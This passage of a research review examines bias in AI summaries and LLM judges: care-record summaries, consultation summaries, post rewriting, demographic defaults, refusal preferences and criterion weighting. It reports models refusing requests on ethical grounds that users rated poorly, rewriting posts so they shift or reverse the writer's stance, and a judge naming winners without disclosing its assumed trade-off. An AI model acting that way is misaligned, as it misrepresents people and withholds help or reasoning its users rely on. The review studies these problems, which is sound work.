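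The largest gap was in the word "text", which Gemma used 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. It often began a woman's summary with a phrase like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs" and a man's with "Mr Smith has care needs". This may explain part of the gap in health words, because an opening about the text leaves less room for diagnoses when there is a length limit. Gemma also used both "able" (848 times against 689) and "unable" more often for men. The evidence that it consistently made women sound healthier is therefore weaker than the evidence that it described them less directly.

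The words that attracted most attention were also fairly rare. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each sex, so "complex" appeared in at most one in 22 of the men's and one in 35 of the women's. An officer would not have seen the word in most pairs. But across a large caseload, a small, consistent difference could move people up or down a queue.

Rickman searched every summary from all four models for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where the original record did not contain the term. Invention was therefore too rare to explain the gap between Gemma's summaries for men and women, and it is more likely that Gemma left facts out of the women's summaries.

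These models generate text partly at random, so two summaries of one record will differ even if the gender stays the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* points out that researchers rarely compare the changes after a swap with those that occur without one. Rickman's totals over thousands of summaries mostly average out this random variation, and Llama 3 is a partial control, since it also generated text partly at random and showed no gap. Any single striking pair of summaries could still differ by chance. Rickman also ran the test on about 400 invented case notes and again found differences with Gemma and none with Llama 3.

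### What the care study leaves open

Rickman did not observe any care decisions. An officer who reads that a woman is managing "despite" her impairments might give her fewer hours of care, or might visit her and see that she is not managing. Rickman thinks it would be optimistic to expect a visit to undo the first impression entirely. That is reasonable but untested. The records were also short and came from one area, whereas these tools are attractive because they can condense files going back decades.

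The models are now old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on newer ones. According to LSE, over half of England's councils use language models to support social workers, but it is unclear which ones. A council cannot infer from the results for Gemma or Llama 3 how its current supplier's model behaves. The Llama 3 result may not even apply to that model's summaries of other material, since Rickman cites work that found more gender bias in its summaries of Wikipedia content.

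The nearest recent evidence is *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), which examines open models' summaries of life-story interviews. The researchers found that the summaries differed by race and gender, for example by emphasising work for Black women and leisure for white women. Larger models did not necessarily do better, and may have added more slant when they had to interpret the stories rather than stay close to them. Psychologists who read the summaries found that the models gave too little weight to emotionally important events.

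### Rare opinions in public consultations

Unlike a care summary, which describes one person, a summary of a public consultation has to represent thousands. At least seven US federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse public comments, according to Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) is the largest test of how well models summarise people's opinions. The researchers collected 300 written opinions from Americans on each of ten questions, on subjects such as tariffs, tipping, refugees and how AI has changed people's lives. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of subsets of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on a question, then rated one summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether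 policymakers should use it. They also compared the summary with another one.

The researchers used these ratings to train a judge model, described below, which then scored 18 summarising models on a scale from 0 to 1. Overall scores ranged only from 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.62 for GPT-5 Mini. Giving a model more opinions improved its scores up to about 100, but made little difference after that.

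To see who was left out, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. Those who said yes were represented less well in the summaries, by as much as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also identified unusual opinions automatically, by converting each opinion into a list of numbers and finding those furthest from their neighbours. On all ten questions combined, these opinions scored about 0.036 lower than the rest, or roughly 0.3 points on the raters' five-point scale. The gap was similar for all 18 models.

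The two methods identified largely different people. Many who felt they were in a minority expressed fairly common opinions, often with phrases such as "I'm not sure". People with statistically unusual opinions, like the person who used AI to help ferment kombucha, often did not realise they were unusual. Both groups lost coverage, but a rule designed to protect one group would leave out most of the other.

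The researchers found no important order bias in their analysis, although the paper's introduction lists it among the findings. They gave GPT-5 Mini and a Qwen3 model lists of 500 and 1,000 comments and compared how well the summaries covered comments at each position. Coverage fluctuated along the list without rising or falling consistently. So, at least for these two models, summaries of long lists do not seem to show the preference for the first option that Rozado found when models chose between CVs.

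Merging can also make an argument disappear. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a proposed rule about what food shops must stock to accept federal food benefits. All four distinguished support from opposition with average accuracies between 93% and 96%. But when asked for each comment's main argument, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced about 235 different themes on average, Llama 3.3 70B 162 and Mistral Medium 137. An official using Mistral would see a much shorter list of public concerns than one using GPT-5.4 or Gemini.

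Some of that difference is only vocabulary, since two labels can name the same idea. But it still shows that a high score on support and opposition is weak evidence that the arguments survived. When Najera and colleagues gave the models a list of 17 categories written by experts, deep disagreements between the models disappeared because the models could no longer express them. In a smaller test, a human reader labelled 40 comments and then revised the labels after seeing the models' suggestions. The revisions often introduced a framing that none of the models had offered.

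### Can a model grade the summaries?

The deliberation researchers also checked whether LLM judges could replace their human raters. They gave each judge the same instructions as a rater, along with that rater's question, written opinion and pair of summaries. Larger models agreed with the raters more than smaller ones, but no correlation exceeded 0.4 on any of the four qualities.

The researchers then trained their own judge from DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that processes text but does not generate it. They trained it on 3,600 of the human judgements and tested it on the other 900. Averaged over the four qualities, its scores correlated with the raters' at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model on that test. The DeBERTa judge took 0.03 seconds per item, while most of the others took more than eight seconds.

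This is a clear improvement, but the trained judge had already seen thousands of ratings on the same ten questions, so part of its lead may come from having learned how people answer this particular survey. Only one person judged each item, so there is no human baseline to show whether 0.48 is close to the best anyone could do. The judge's ranking of summarising models on representativeness had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking, but it covered only five models.

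The raters also had not contributed to the consultations they were judging. A rater might therefore give a summary a low score because nobody in the sample held her view, rather than because the model left it out. The researchers did measure minority coverage using opinions that the summarising model had read, but the judge produced those scores. If the judge is less reliable on unusual opinions, which were rare in its training data, its errors could account for part of the minority gap.

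### How much of the loss is just compression?

Suppose 1,000 people comment on tariffs: 600 say prices will rise, 300 say jobs will be safer, 90 worry about farm exports, and 10 say tariffs help restart conversations about race (an opinion one real participant gave). A summary with room for three points covers the most people, 990, by listing the three most common views. That choice leaves out the ten even if the summariser has no opinion about them.

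The deliberation researchers tested whether being in a small group lowers a person's score by itself. They drew random groups of the same size as the minority groups and found a gap of only about 0.001 between those groups and everyone else, so group size alone does not lower scores. But people chosen at random mostly hold common views, which a summary covers well, so the control doesn't show what would happen to rare views under a summariser with no bias from training.

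The similar gap across 18 models could come from overlapping training data, but compression would produce it too. The benchmark has no human-written summaries of the same opinions to show how much a careful person would leave out in the same space. A better test would compare how often models keep each of two equally rare views. If 10 people in 1,000 mention loneliness and 10 mention medication, compression alone wouldn't explain why a model regularly keeps only medication.

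Some of the loss seems avoidable. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes a method in which a model first estimates how common each opinion is and then writes the summary. This can improve coverage of minority opinions in larger models, though smaller ones often fail at the first step. Other systems select participants' own statements, with a guarantee of representation, instead of writing a summary. If a different method can keep a rare view in a summary of the same length, then shortening the text did not make its loss inevitable.

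Rickman's experiment separates the two causes better, at least for gender. Gemma had the same facts and length limits for women as for men, so the need to save space cannot explain why it wrote about them differently. It had to leave things out to be brief, but something it had learned made what it left out depend on gender. Nobody has yet produced a comparable estimate for opinions, or for subjects like a lost choir that a model may leave out of everyone's summary.

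### When there is nothing to compress

Researchers can remove compression by asking a model to write its own comments. Spangher and colleagues did this with proposed US regulations and compared the results with a collection of 42.3 million public comments. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched something that real commenters had raised. The models tended to criticise proposals in general terms, with fewer citations, specific details and arguments from personal experience. For most models, overlap was highest with government commenters (up to 68% of claims) and lowest with labour unions (as little as 26%). Telling the models to adopt a persona did not remove the skew.

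A model that seldom mentions personal experience when it writes a comment may also give it little space when it summarises one. This bias would come from training rather than from shortening the text, but the experiment tested only writing, so the link to summaries is a guess.

The rewriting experiment by Tsirtsis and colleagues comes closer, because the model is given a person's text and told to preserve its "voice and meaning". They gave nine models, eight of them open, human posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. A group of five classifiers scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after rewriting, and the bias was the change in score. In the main analysis, the researchers kept only posts that stayed on the same side, reasoning that users would reject a version that reversed their view. Gemma 3 12B still moved posts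 towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards "against". Other models had broadly similar patterns.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also counted the reversals they had set aside. The table gives the share of posts that changed sides with Gemma and with GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model tested.

| Topic | Gemma, for to against | Gemma, against to for | Luna, for to against | Luna, against to for |
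|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Abortion | 1.7% | 16.6% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |

Luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma, though its reversals on feminism and climate change were still very one-sided. Some of these are probably measurement errors. The classifiers mislabelled about 18% of human posts on feminism, and no human readers checked the rewritten ones. The classifiers had also learned to recognise opposition from real tweets, which are often rude or sarcastic, so they might have scored an objection as less opposed after a model made it polite, even though a reader would see the same objection. The published examples suggest that missed sarcasm and removed hostility do cause some of the changes. But a model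 that turns a sarcastic post into sincere support still misrepresents the writer's opinion.

To test whether the shifts followed the models' own views, the researchers asked each model to write a statement about each topic and scored it with the same classifiers. Across the combinations of model and topic, stated opinion and average shift had a correlation of 0.41, so differences in stated opinion account for only about 17% of the variation in the shifts. On atheism, the models wrote favourable statements but made posts less favourable. An audit that only asks a model for its opinions would therefore miss much of how it changes the opinions in other people's posts.

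Tsirtsis and colleagues also worked out how a small shift could grow on a social network. In their model, each person's opinion is a weighted average of her starting view, with weight $\lambda$, and her contacts' posts, with weight $1-\lambda$. An AI system edits every post, keeping a share $m$ of the original opinion and replacing the rest with its own fixed position. Suppose everyone is equally stubborn and equally influential. If one round of editing moves the average opinion by $B$, the eventual shift is

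$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)}\,B$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.2 and $m$ at 0.8, the shift grows to about 2.2 times its original size. In simulations on a real Twitter network where 60% of users accepted the edits, it grew to up to 8.9 times. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, and the researchers did not measure opinion changes on an actual platform.

The same researchers found a slant that depended partly on the model's instructions, rather than on compression or training alone. On the social network X, Grok can explain posts to readers. The researchers ran X's published instructions for this feature on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them, and collected 1,170 explanatory claims. Grok's claims supported the anti-abortion posts about 24 percentage points more often than the abortion-rights posts. They then removed the instructions one at a time.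 The bias was no longer statistically significant without the one that asked for "truthful and based insights" and for "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". In the same way, a council's instruction to concentrate on clinical risk could lead a model to leave out Joan's choir when it would otherwise have mentioned it.

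## Whose judgements do models reproduce by default?

Users can tell a model what to concentrate on, but most prompts don't specify whose priorities to use. The model's scores and summaries will still resemble some people's judgements more than others'. Researchers study this by giving models questions that people of known age, race, education or income have already answered, and comparing the answers.

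*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. The base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to people who were liberal, well paid and well educated. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the base model davinci scored 0.801 with people earning under $30,000 a year and 0.777 with people earning $100,000 or more. The post-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.692 and 0.708 with the same two groups.

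The two income groups switched order after post-training, but the larger change was that the model matched both less closely. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, and large groups of people rarely agree that much. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any of the models was.

All nine models were a poor match for people over 65, widowed people and people who often attend religious services. OpenAI had reported that almost none of the raters for InstructGPT, an early post-trained model, were 65 or over. This could explain part of the mismatch but not all of it, because the base models, which were trained without raters, had the same weakness.

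OpenAI and AI21 Labs have long since replaced these models, but researchers still use the same score, so it helps to understand how the score works before relying on it.

### Why averages are not enough

Suppose people rate how offensive a comment is on a scale with $K$ points. Let $p_j$ be the share of one group's ratings at point $j$, and $q_j$ the share of another group's, or of a model's. The *earth mover's distance* treats the ratings as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount moved times the number of points it moves. On a line of ordered points, this equals the sum of the gaps between the running totals:

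$$\text{EMD}(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|\sum_{j \le k} p_j - \sum_{j \le k} q_j\right|$$

The greatest possible distance is $K-1$, when everyone in one group picks the lowest point and everyone in the other picks the highest. Dividing by that and subtracting from 1 gives a similarity score between 0 and 1:

$$s(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\text{EMD}(p,q)}{K-1}$$

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives an example of real ratings by four men and four women. They used a five-point scale to rate how offensive they found a Reddit comment whose writer hoped the courts would strike down laws on what women can do with their bodies. Two of the men rated it slightly offensive, the second point on the scale, and two chose the middle. Two of the women rated it not offensive at all, one chose the middle, and one rated it very offensive.

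| Point on the scale | Men | Women | Men, running total | Women, running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (not offensive at all) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 (very offensive) | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 1, so the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. But if the five points are spaced evenly from 0 to 1, both groups have an average rating of 0.375. A researcher who compared only averages would conclude that the men and women agreed, and would rate a judge that predicted 0.375 for both groups as perfectly accurate.

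### The default rater in 23 open models

Occhipinti and colleagues used this score to test 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters as judges, of which 11 were base models and 12 were post-trained. The models rated how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite workplace emails were. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the five points on the rating scale with ratings from 971 people. The 7,210 texts had about six ratings each.

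When given no information about whose view to take, the models were on average closest to White and college-educated raters. Their closeness to White and Black raters differed by an average of 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for post-trained ones. Multiplying by four converts these gaps back into distances, which are like moving 36% and 19% of the probability by one point on the scale.

Those sizes are partly an artefact of how many raters each group had. There were far fewer Black and Asian raters than White ones, so often only one Black person had rated a given text. If a group would split evenly between two neighbouring points on the scale, a model that predicts exactly that split scores 1 when many members rate the text, but only 0.875 when one member does, because a single rating falls on only one of the two points. That loss is bigger than either racial gap. The researchers repeated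 the comparison using one randomly chosen rating per group for each text. The gaps shrank, and a few of the base models' gaps reversed, but all twelve post-trained models still matched White raters more closely than Black ones. The direction of the racial default is therefore well supported for post-trained models, but its size is uncertain.

The tendency to match college-educated raters is less general. On offensiveness, nine of the twelve post-trained models were closest to people who had not gone beyond high school. There was no gender default, with gaps between men and women averaging less than 0.01. Men and women also gave almost the same average ratings for offensiveness and politeness, so models had little room to match one group better than the other.

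Base models' judgements were generally closest to those of the oldest raters, aged 60 to 69, while most post-trained models' judgements were closest to those of the youngest. The data included one rater in their seventies and one in their eighties, but the researchers dropped both because one person cannot represent an age group. The study therefore gives no evidence about how closely models' judgements match those of people Joan and Peter's age.

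Other work supports the racial result but suggests that race explains little of the disagreement between models and people. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) had earlier tested GPT-4o and Claude on some of the same ratings and, according to Occhipinti and colleagues, also found the models furthest from Black raters and no closer to one gender than the other. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on five collections of ratings of offensive or hateful text, with about 220,000 ratings. The only difference it found in every collection that allowed the comparison was that the models agreed less with Black raters than with White raters. Both models agreed more with women in four collections and more with men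 in the fifth.

Alipour and colleagues then tried to predict whether a model and a rater would give exactly the same label. Race and gender barely helped (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means no help). Adding how hard the text was to rate, how readily the rater took offence, and how much the rater agreed with others in the same group raised the figure to 0.213. This shows that two people of the same race can differ greatly, but race may still matter, because readiness to take offence may be one of the ways in which groups differ. If Black raters notice insults that others miss, controlling for sensitivity removes part of what the researchers wanted to measure.

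The default may differ for other kinds of judgement. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models' and people's judgements of what counts as reasonable in law, and found that strong alignment with one group on a particular question was relatively rare. But small differences in alignment tended to be in the same direction across the whole set of questions, so they could add up.

### Telling the judge to be someone else

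If a model's default answers are closest to those of White raters, an obvious remedy is to tell it whose view to take. *Demographic prompting* adds a line such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are Black" before the question. Occhipinti and colleagues scored each model's answers, with and without this line, against the ratings of the group named in it. A positive change means the line moved the model's answers closer to that group's ratings.

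Telling base models to answer as a member of a particular group generally worked. Ten of the eleven improved on average, and as a set they moved closer to every racial, gender and educational group. For post-trained models the average effect was close to zero, because gains for some groups cancelled losses for others. These models moved towards White raters and men, and away from women, Asian raters and Black raters. The loss for Black raters was 0.033 over the three tasks and 0.074 on offensiveness alone. The largest loss came from telling post-trained models to answer as a Black woman, which made them match Black women's offensiveness ratings less well, by 0.087.

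Naming some groups moved the post-trained models' average ratings too far or in the wrong direction. On the scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found the comments 0.052 more offensive than raters in general did, but naming them raised the models' ratings by 0.080, about one and a half times the actual difference. Women rated the comments only 0.003 more offensive than the general average, but naming them raised the models' ratings by 0.039. On politeness, Asian raters were a little harsher than average, but naming them made the models' ratings more generous.

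Most of the gains and losses came from profiles shifting the models' ratings up or down overall. On offensiveness, the more a profile raised a model's ratings, the less closely they matched those of the people it named (a correlation of −0.93). On politeness, the models' ratings started too low, averaging 0.38 against people's 0.58, so a profile that raised them usually improved the match even when the named group's ratings were no higher than anyone else's. An improved score after demographic prompting is therefore poor evidence that a model has captured a group's point of view. Rewording the prompt as an interview, in which the model describes itself as a member of the group, made the results worse for post-trained models.

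*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between base and post-trained models, and also found that one way of asking works better than another. The study put 59 survey questions about the economy to three base models and their post-trained versions. In one condition, the model answered as a member of a group, such as Republicans or Protestants, over many interviews. In the other, it estimated what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

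When role-playing members of different groups, post-trained models roughly doubled the real differences between groups, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their true size. The post-trained 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 misallocated 43% of its answers across the options, compared with 27% for a guess that every option is equally popular. When it estimated the percentages directly, its error fell to 19%. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on estimates, had an error of 14%. Post-training apparently left Olmo with usable information about what groups think but made it worse at answering as their members.

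Newer models have much of this information. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 estimated how particular groups' answers to opinion surveys differed from the national figure. They got the direction right for about 79% to 83% of 382 real differences, counting an estimate equal to the national figure as half right. A council would therefore probably learn more by asking such a model what older applicants tend to care about than by telling it to answer as an 81-year-old. But these tests used surveys that pollsters had already run on thousands of people, and nobody has run such a survey on what people like Joan want in a care summary.

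### Whose opinions reward models reward

Reward models built on different base models prefer different words, as described earlier. *Reward Model Perspectives* asks which people's opinions they prefer.

The study, published in November 2025, gave seven open reward models survey questions paired with each possible answer. It converted each model's scores into shares that sum to 1 and compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. How well a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model. On a second collection of questions, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But the models largely matched the same groups better and worse, with an average correlation of 0.67 between their rankings. The rankings were most similar for income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.80), and much less similar for education (0.42) and ethnicity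 (0.30).

The best-matched people were Americans from the South with less formal education, which seems to contradict the college-educated default that Occhipinti and colleagues found. But the two studies used different models, and one measured opinions while the other measured ratings of a text's tone. Even within the tone ratings, the educational default changed with the task. The scoring may also contribute, because a reward model whose scores are close together produces a nearly even spread of answers, which matches whichever groups are most divided among themselves. Neither study supports the simple conclusion that models reproduce graduates' judgements.

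Demographic prompting hardly affected the reward models, and in most cases they matched a group better when the prompt did not mention it. A result more directly relevant to care comes from a test that offers a stereotyped answer, an unstereotyped one and "unknown". All the models did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups, such as women or Hispanic people. Most of the data dates from the third quarter of 2024 and the reward models are older still, so these results need repeating on current models.

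### Refusals that judges like and users don't

Some default judgements don't belong to any demographic group. When a model declines to answer on moral grounds, for instance by replying that the request could cause harm, other models rate the reply higher than users do.

*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared how users and models judged 49,938 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt and pick the better of two unnamed models' replies. The models judging the pairs were GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. A classifier that had agreed with human labels 88% of the time sorted the replies into types. Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons with users, 31% with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama. Users declared many more ties than the models did, which lowers all the win rates based on their judgements, so the ratio of wins to losses is a fairer comparison.

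| Type of reply | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Refusal for technical reasons | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

The model judges, Llama and GPT-4o, almost agree with users about ordinary answers and differ only a little about technical refusals, in which a model explains that it lacks something such as live news. They differ a lot from users about ethical refusals. After adjustment for the reply's length and its similarity to the prompt, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o.

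Pasch's explanation is that developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the models then favour such refusals when judging other models' responses. This is plausible and fits the much smaller difference for technical refusals, but a proper test would need to compare models' judgements before and after that training. The preference could also spread, because developers use LLM judges to choose between models and to train new ones.

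Pasch takes no side on who is right. The users aren't necessarily right, because they wanted an answer and may not be the people most affected by it. If a prompt asks for a letter to frighten a neighbour, the neighbour has more at stake than the user and would presumably vote for the refusal. On other prompts, the refusal is merely unhelpful and affects only the user. The gap of 23 percentage points between GPT-4o's win rate and the users' includes both kinds of prompt, and Chatbot Arena doesn't collect votes from other people the answers could affect.

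### Five communities and five judges

Most of these studies compare models with Americans. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people from five African communities to judge AI-written and AI-illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes in those communities. The communities were the Hausa of northern Nigeria, the Luo and Kikuyu of Kenya, the AmaXhosa of South Africa and the Xichangana of Mozambique. Each person scored about 40 of the 199 stories from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted the community, and five models, including GPT-5.5, scored the stories by the same rubric.

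The table shows how closely people within each community agreed with one another, measured by an intraclass correlation, and how closely the models' scores correlated with theirs. A perfect score on either measure is 1.

| Community | Agreement among its members | Models' correlation with them |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| Luo | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Kikuyu | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.50 to 0.64 |
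| AmaXhosa | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.26 to 0.40 |
| Xichangana | 0.33 | 0.39 to 0.51 |

Disagreement within a community can lower a model's correlation with it, which partly explains the low correlations for the Xichangana. It doesn't explain those for the AmaXhosa, who agreed with one another about as much as the Luo did. All five models' judgements correlated strongly with those of the Luo, but none correlated with those of the AmaXhosa well enough to rule out chance. Each correlation is a rough estimate because there were only about 40 stories per community, but the difference between the Luo and the AmaXhosa is too large for that alone to explain.

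Correlation also does not show whether scores are too high or too low overall. The Xichangana gave their stories an average of 24.5 out of 100, while the models gave them between 60 and 69. An organisation that published anything the models scored over 50 would have approved a set of stories that the people in them considered a failure. GPT-5.5 and one other model made the opposite error for the Kikuyu, scoring their stories 14 to 16 points too low.

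The participants noticed problems that an outsider would miss. Stories about three of the communities mentioned *sadza*, a Zimbabwean food that none of them considered theirs. One story described a traditional Xhosa dance as food. The Mozambican stories were in fluent but Brazilian Portuguese, and in one a man wore a hat during a hospital consultation, which a participant called disrespectful. Other stories contained no mistakes but still failed because they were generic. An AmaXhosa participant described one as "a story anybody from any culture could narrate". Joan's summary has a similar fault, since every line is true but it leaves out the choir.

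As Ochieng and colleagues acknowledge, three or four people can't represent a whole community. The Xichangana stories also differed from the others in language as well as culture. The researchers gave the models no examples of each community's scores, which might have corrected errors in the overall level of the models' scores.

### Is there a default to find?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that much of this research measures the effects of questionnaire design rather than the model. They put 180 survey questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, and changed only the presentation. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey (0.114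 on a scale from 0 to 1). Reversing the options could therefore lead a researcher to conclude that the same model aligned with a different culture.

The models' preferences were also unstable in a more realistic task, judging cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist. These preferences changed when the researchers asked for reasons before the rating, or told the model that it was a careers coach instead of a hiring manager. Comparing two letters directly also tended to produce more extreme preferences than rating each alone, much as it did in the hiring experiments described earlier.

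Khan and colleagues found demographic prompting no more reliable. Models told to answer as people from a particular country would gave answers that were, on average, 6.1 times as far from real people's as one country's answers were from another's. An automatically improved prompt reduced this to 1.9 times. A German would thus be a better stand-in for a Nigerian than a model told to answer as one. This comparison may make the models look slightly worse than they are, because a country's figure combines thousands of people, which tends to pull it towards the middle of the scale, while a model gives a single answer. One real Nigerian might also be far from the Nigerian average.

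The objection is strongest against claims, based on one set of prompts, that a model "has" a country's values, and weaker against comparisons of how well the same answers match different groups. If reversing the answer options makes a model's ratings harsher, its agreement with Black and White raters will usually change together, and it may still agree more with the same group. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompts and option orders. Lower agreement with Black raters has appeared in several rating datasets and in both open and commercial models. Khan and colleagues write that their results do not make such evaluations "fundamentally invalid". They recommend that researchers announce their tests in advance and have others try to break the results.

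Khan and colleagues' best-known example revisits a study by Mazeika and colleagues, in which GPT-4o had to choose between saving lives in different countries and seemed to value some nationalities above others. When Khan and colleagues added "no preference" as an option, GPT-4o chose it every time. When they removed the option, the ranking of countries came back. They conclude that the form of the question produced the ranking, and that it shouldn't be called a deep bias in the model.

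That is a fair criticism of the word "deep", but the ranking did return when the model had to choose. An officer with more requests for home care than money to fund them also has to rank some requests above others.

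## Why can an accurate evaluation still conflict with what stakeholders value?

An officer who ranks requests for home care has to judge how well each option would serve each person (*estimation*) and how much each person's interests should count against the others' (*weighting*). A model can get every estimate right and still produce a ranking that the applicants would reject, because the facts in their files don't determine the weights.

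Suppose a council has two plans for sharing carers' hours among three people, and everyone agrees on how well each plan would serve each of them, from 0 to 1. If $u_i$ is how well a plan serves person $i$ and $w_i$ is that person's weight, the plan's score is

$$S = \sum_i w_i u_i$$

| | First person | Second person | Third person | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
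| Plan A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.62 |
| Plan B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.633 | 0.64 |

With equal weights, plan A wins. Plan B wins if the third person's weight rises slightly, to above 0.375. Two officers could agree on all six estimates and still choose different plans if they weight the people differently.

The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for adding up benefits in this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that he assumed everyone's choices follow the standard axioms of rational choice, and that the decision-maker prefers whatever everyone else unanimously prefers. The decision-maker must then rank options by a weighted sum of individual benefits. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that someone who didn't know which person they would turn out to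 be should treat each possibility as equally likely. Other ethical theories reject the sum altogether. A rule based only on the worst-off person's score favours plan B, where the lowest score is 0.6 instead of 0.2.

### When nobody states the weights

The instructions for an LLM judge often list several criteria without explaining what to do when they conflict. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of two answers to a question about getting to campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other recommends a single option in a few words. Each passes two of four criteria. Depending on how the criteria are weighted, either answer can win 0.70 to 0.30.

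Researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol on 200 pairs of answers in which each answer was better on one criterion and worse on another, showing each pair in both orders. The model named a winner in 176 of the 400 trials, and in 119 of those it did not state which trade-off it had assumed. When the instructions allowed an answer to win only if it was better on some criterion and worse on none, the model never named a winner. It could therefore recognise the conflicts, but often didn't disclose them when the instructions lacked that rule. The researchers built the pairs from simple tasks such as arithmetic, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

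Differences in weighting also help explain why judges disagree with one another. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models compare pairs of responses overall and on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and level of detail. The main comparison excluded two judges that were too sensitive to the order of the responses. The other 19 split 8 to 11 over which of two home-workout plans was better, though all found the same plan more specific and nearly all found the other more insightful. Across the dataset, when two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the qualities.

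Changing only the weights a judge gave those qualities, while keeping its assessments of them fixed, raised its average agreement with reference labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. But the assessments also matter. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

### Judges that change their weights

In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge keeps to one set of weights. They wrote 60 travel plans from five real requests, varying the group size (two, three, five or eight travellers) and the quality of the plan (three levels). They then made 55 versions of each plan with the same itinerary but a different presentation, such as a change in the order in which the plan discussed the travellers. Qwen3.5-Plus, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored every version from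 1 to 10.

One plan was for a photographer, a person with limited mobility and a person with a tight schedule. When only the order in which the plan discussed them changed, Gemini's scores ranged from 3.5 to 5.5 and DeepSeek's from 3.5 to 8.3. For the medium and good plans, the variance between versions rose from 0.59 with two travellers to 1.10 with eight, which was 2.6 times the variance from scoring identical text repeatedly.

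Zheng and colleagues divide this variance into parts. A judge can misestimate how satisfied each traveller would be, it can change how much each traveller counts, and there is some leftover noise. (A small further term comes from the first two errors interacting.) Suppose there are $n$ travellers, each weight has variance $\sigma_w^2$, and the travellers' satisfaction has variance $V$ within the group. If all the weights drift to the same extent, the part due to weighting is

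$$\frac{n^2}{n-1}\,\sigma_w^2\,V$$

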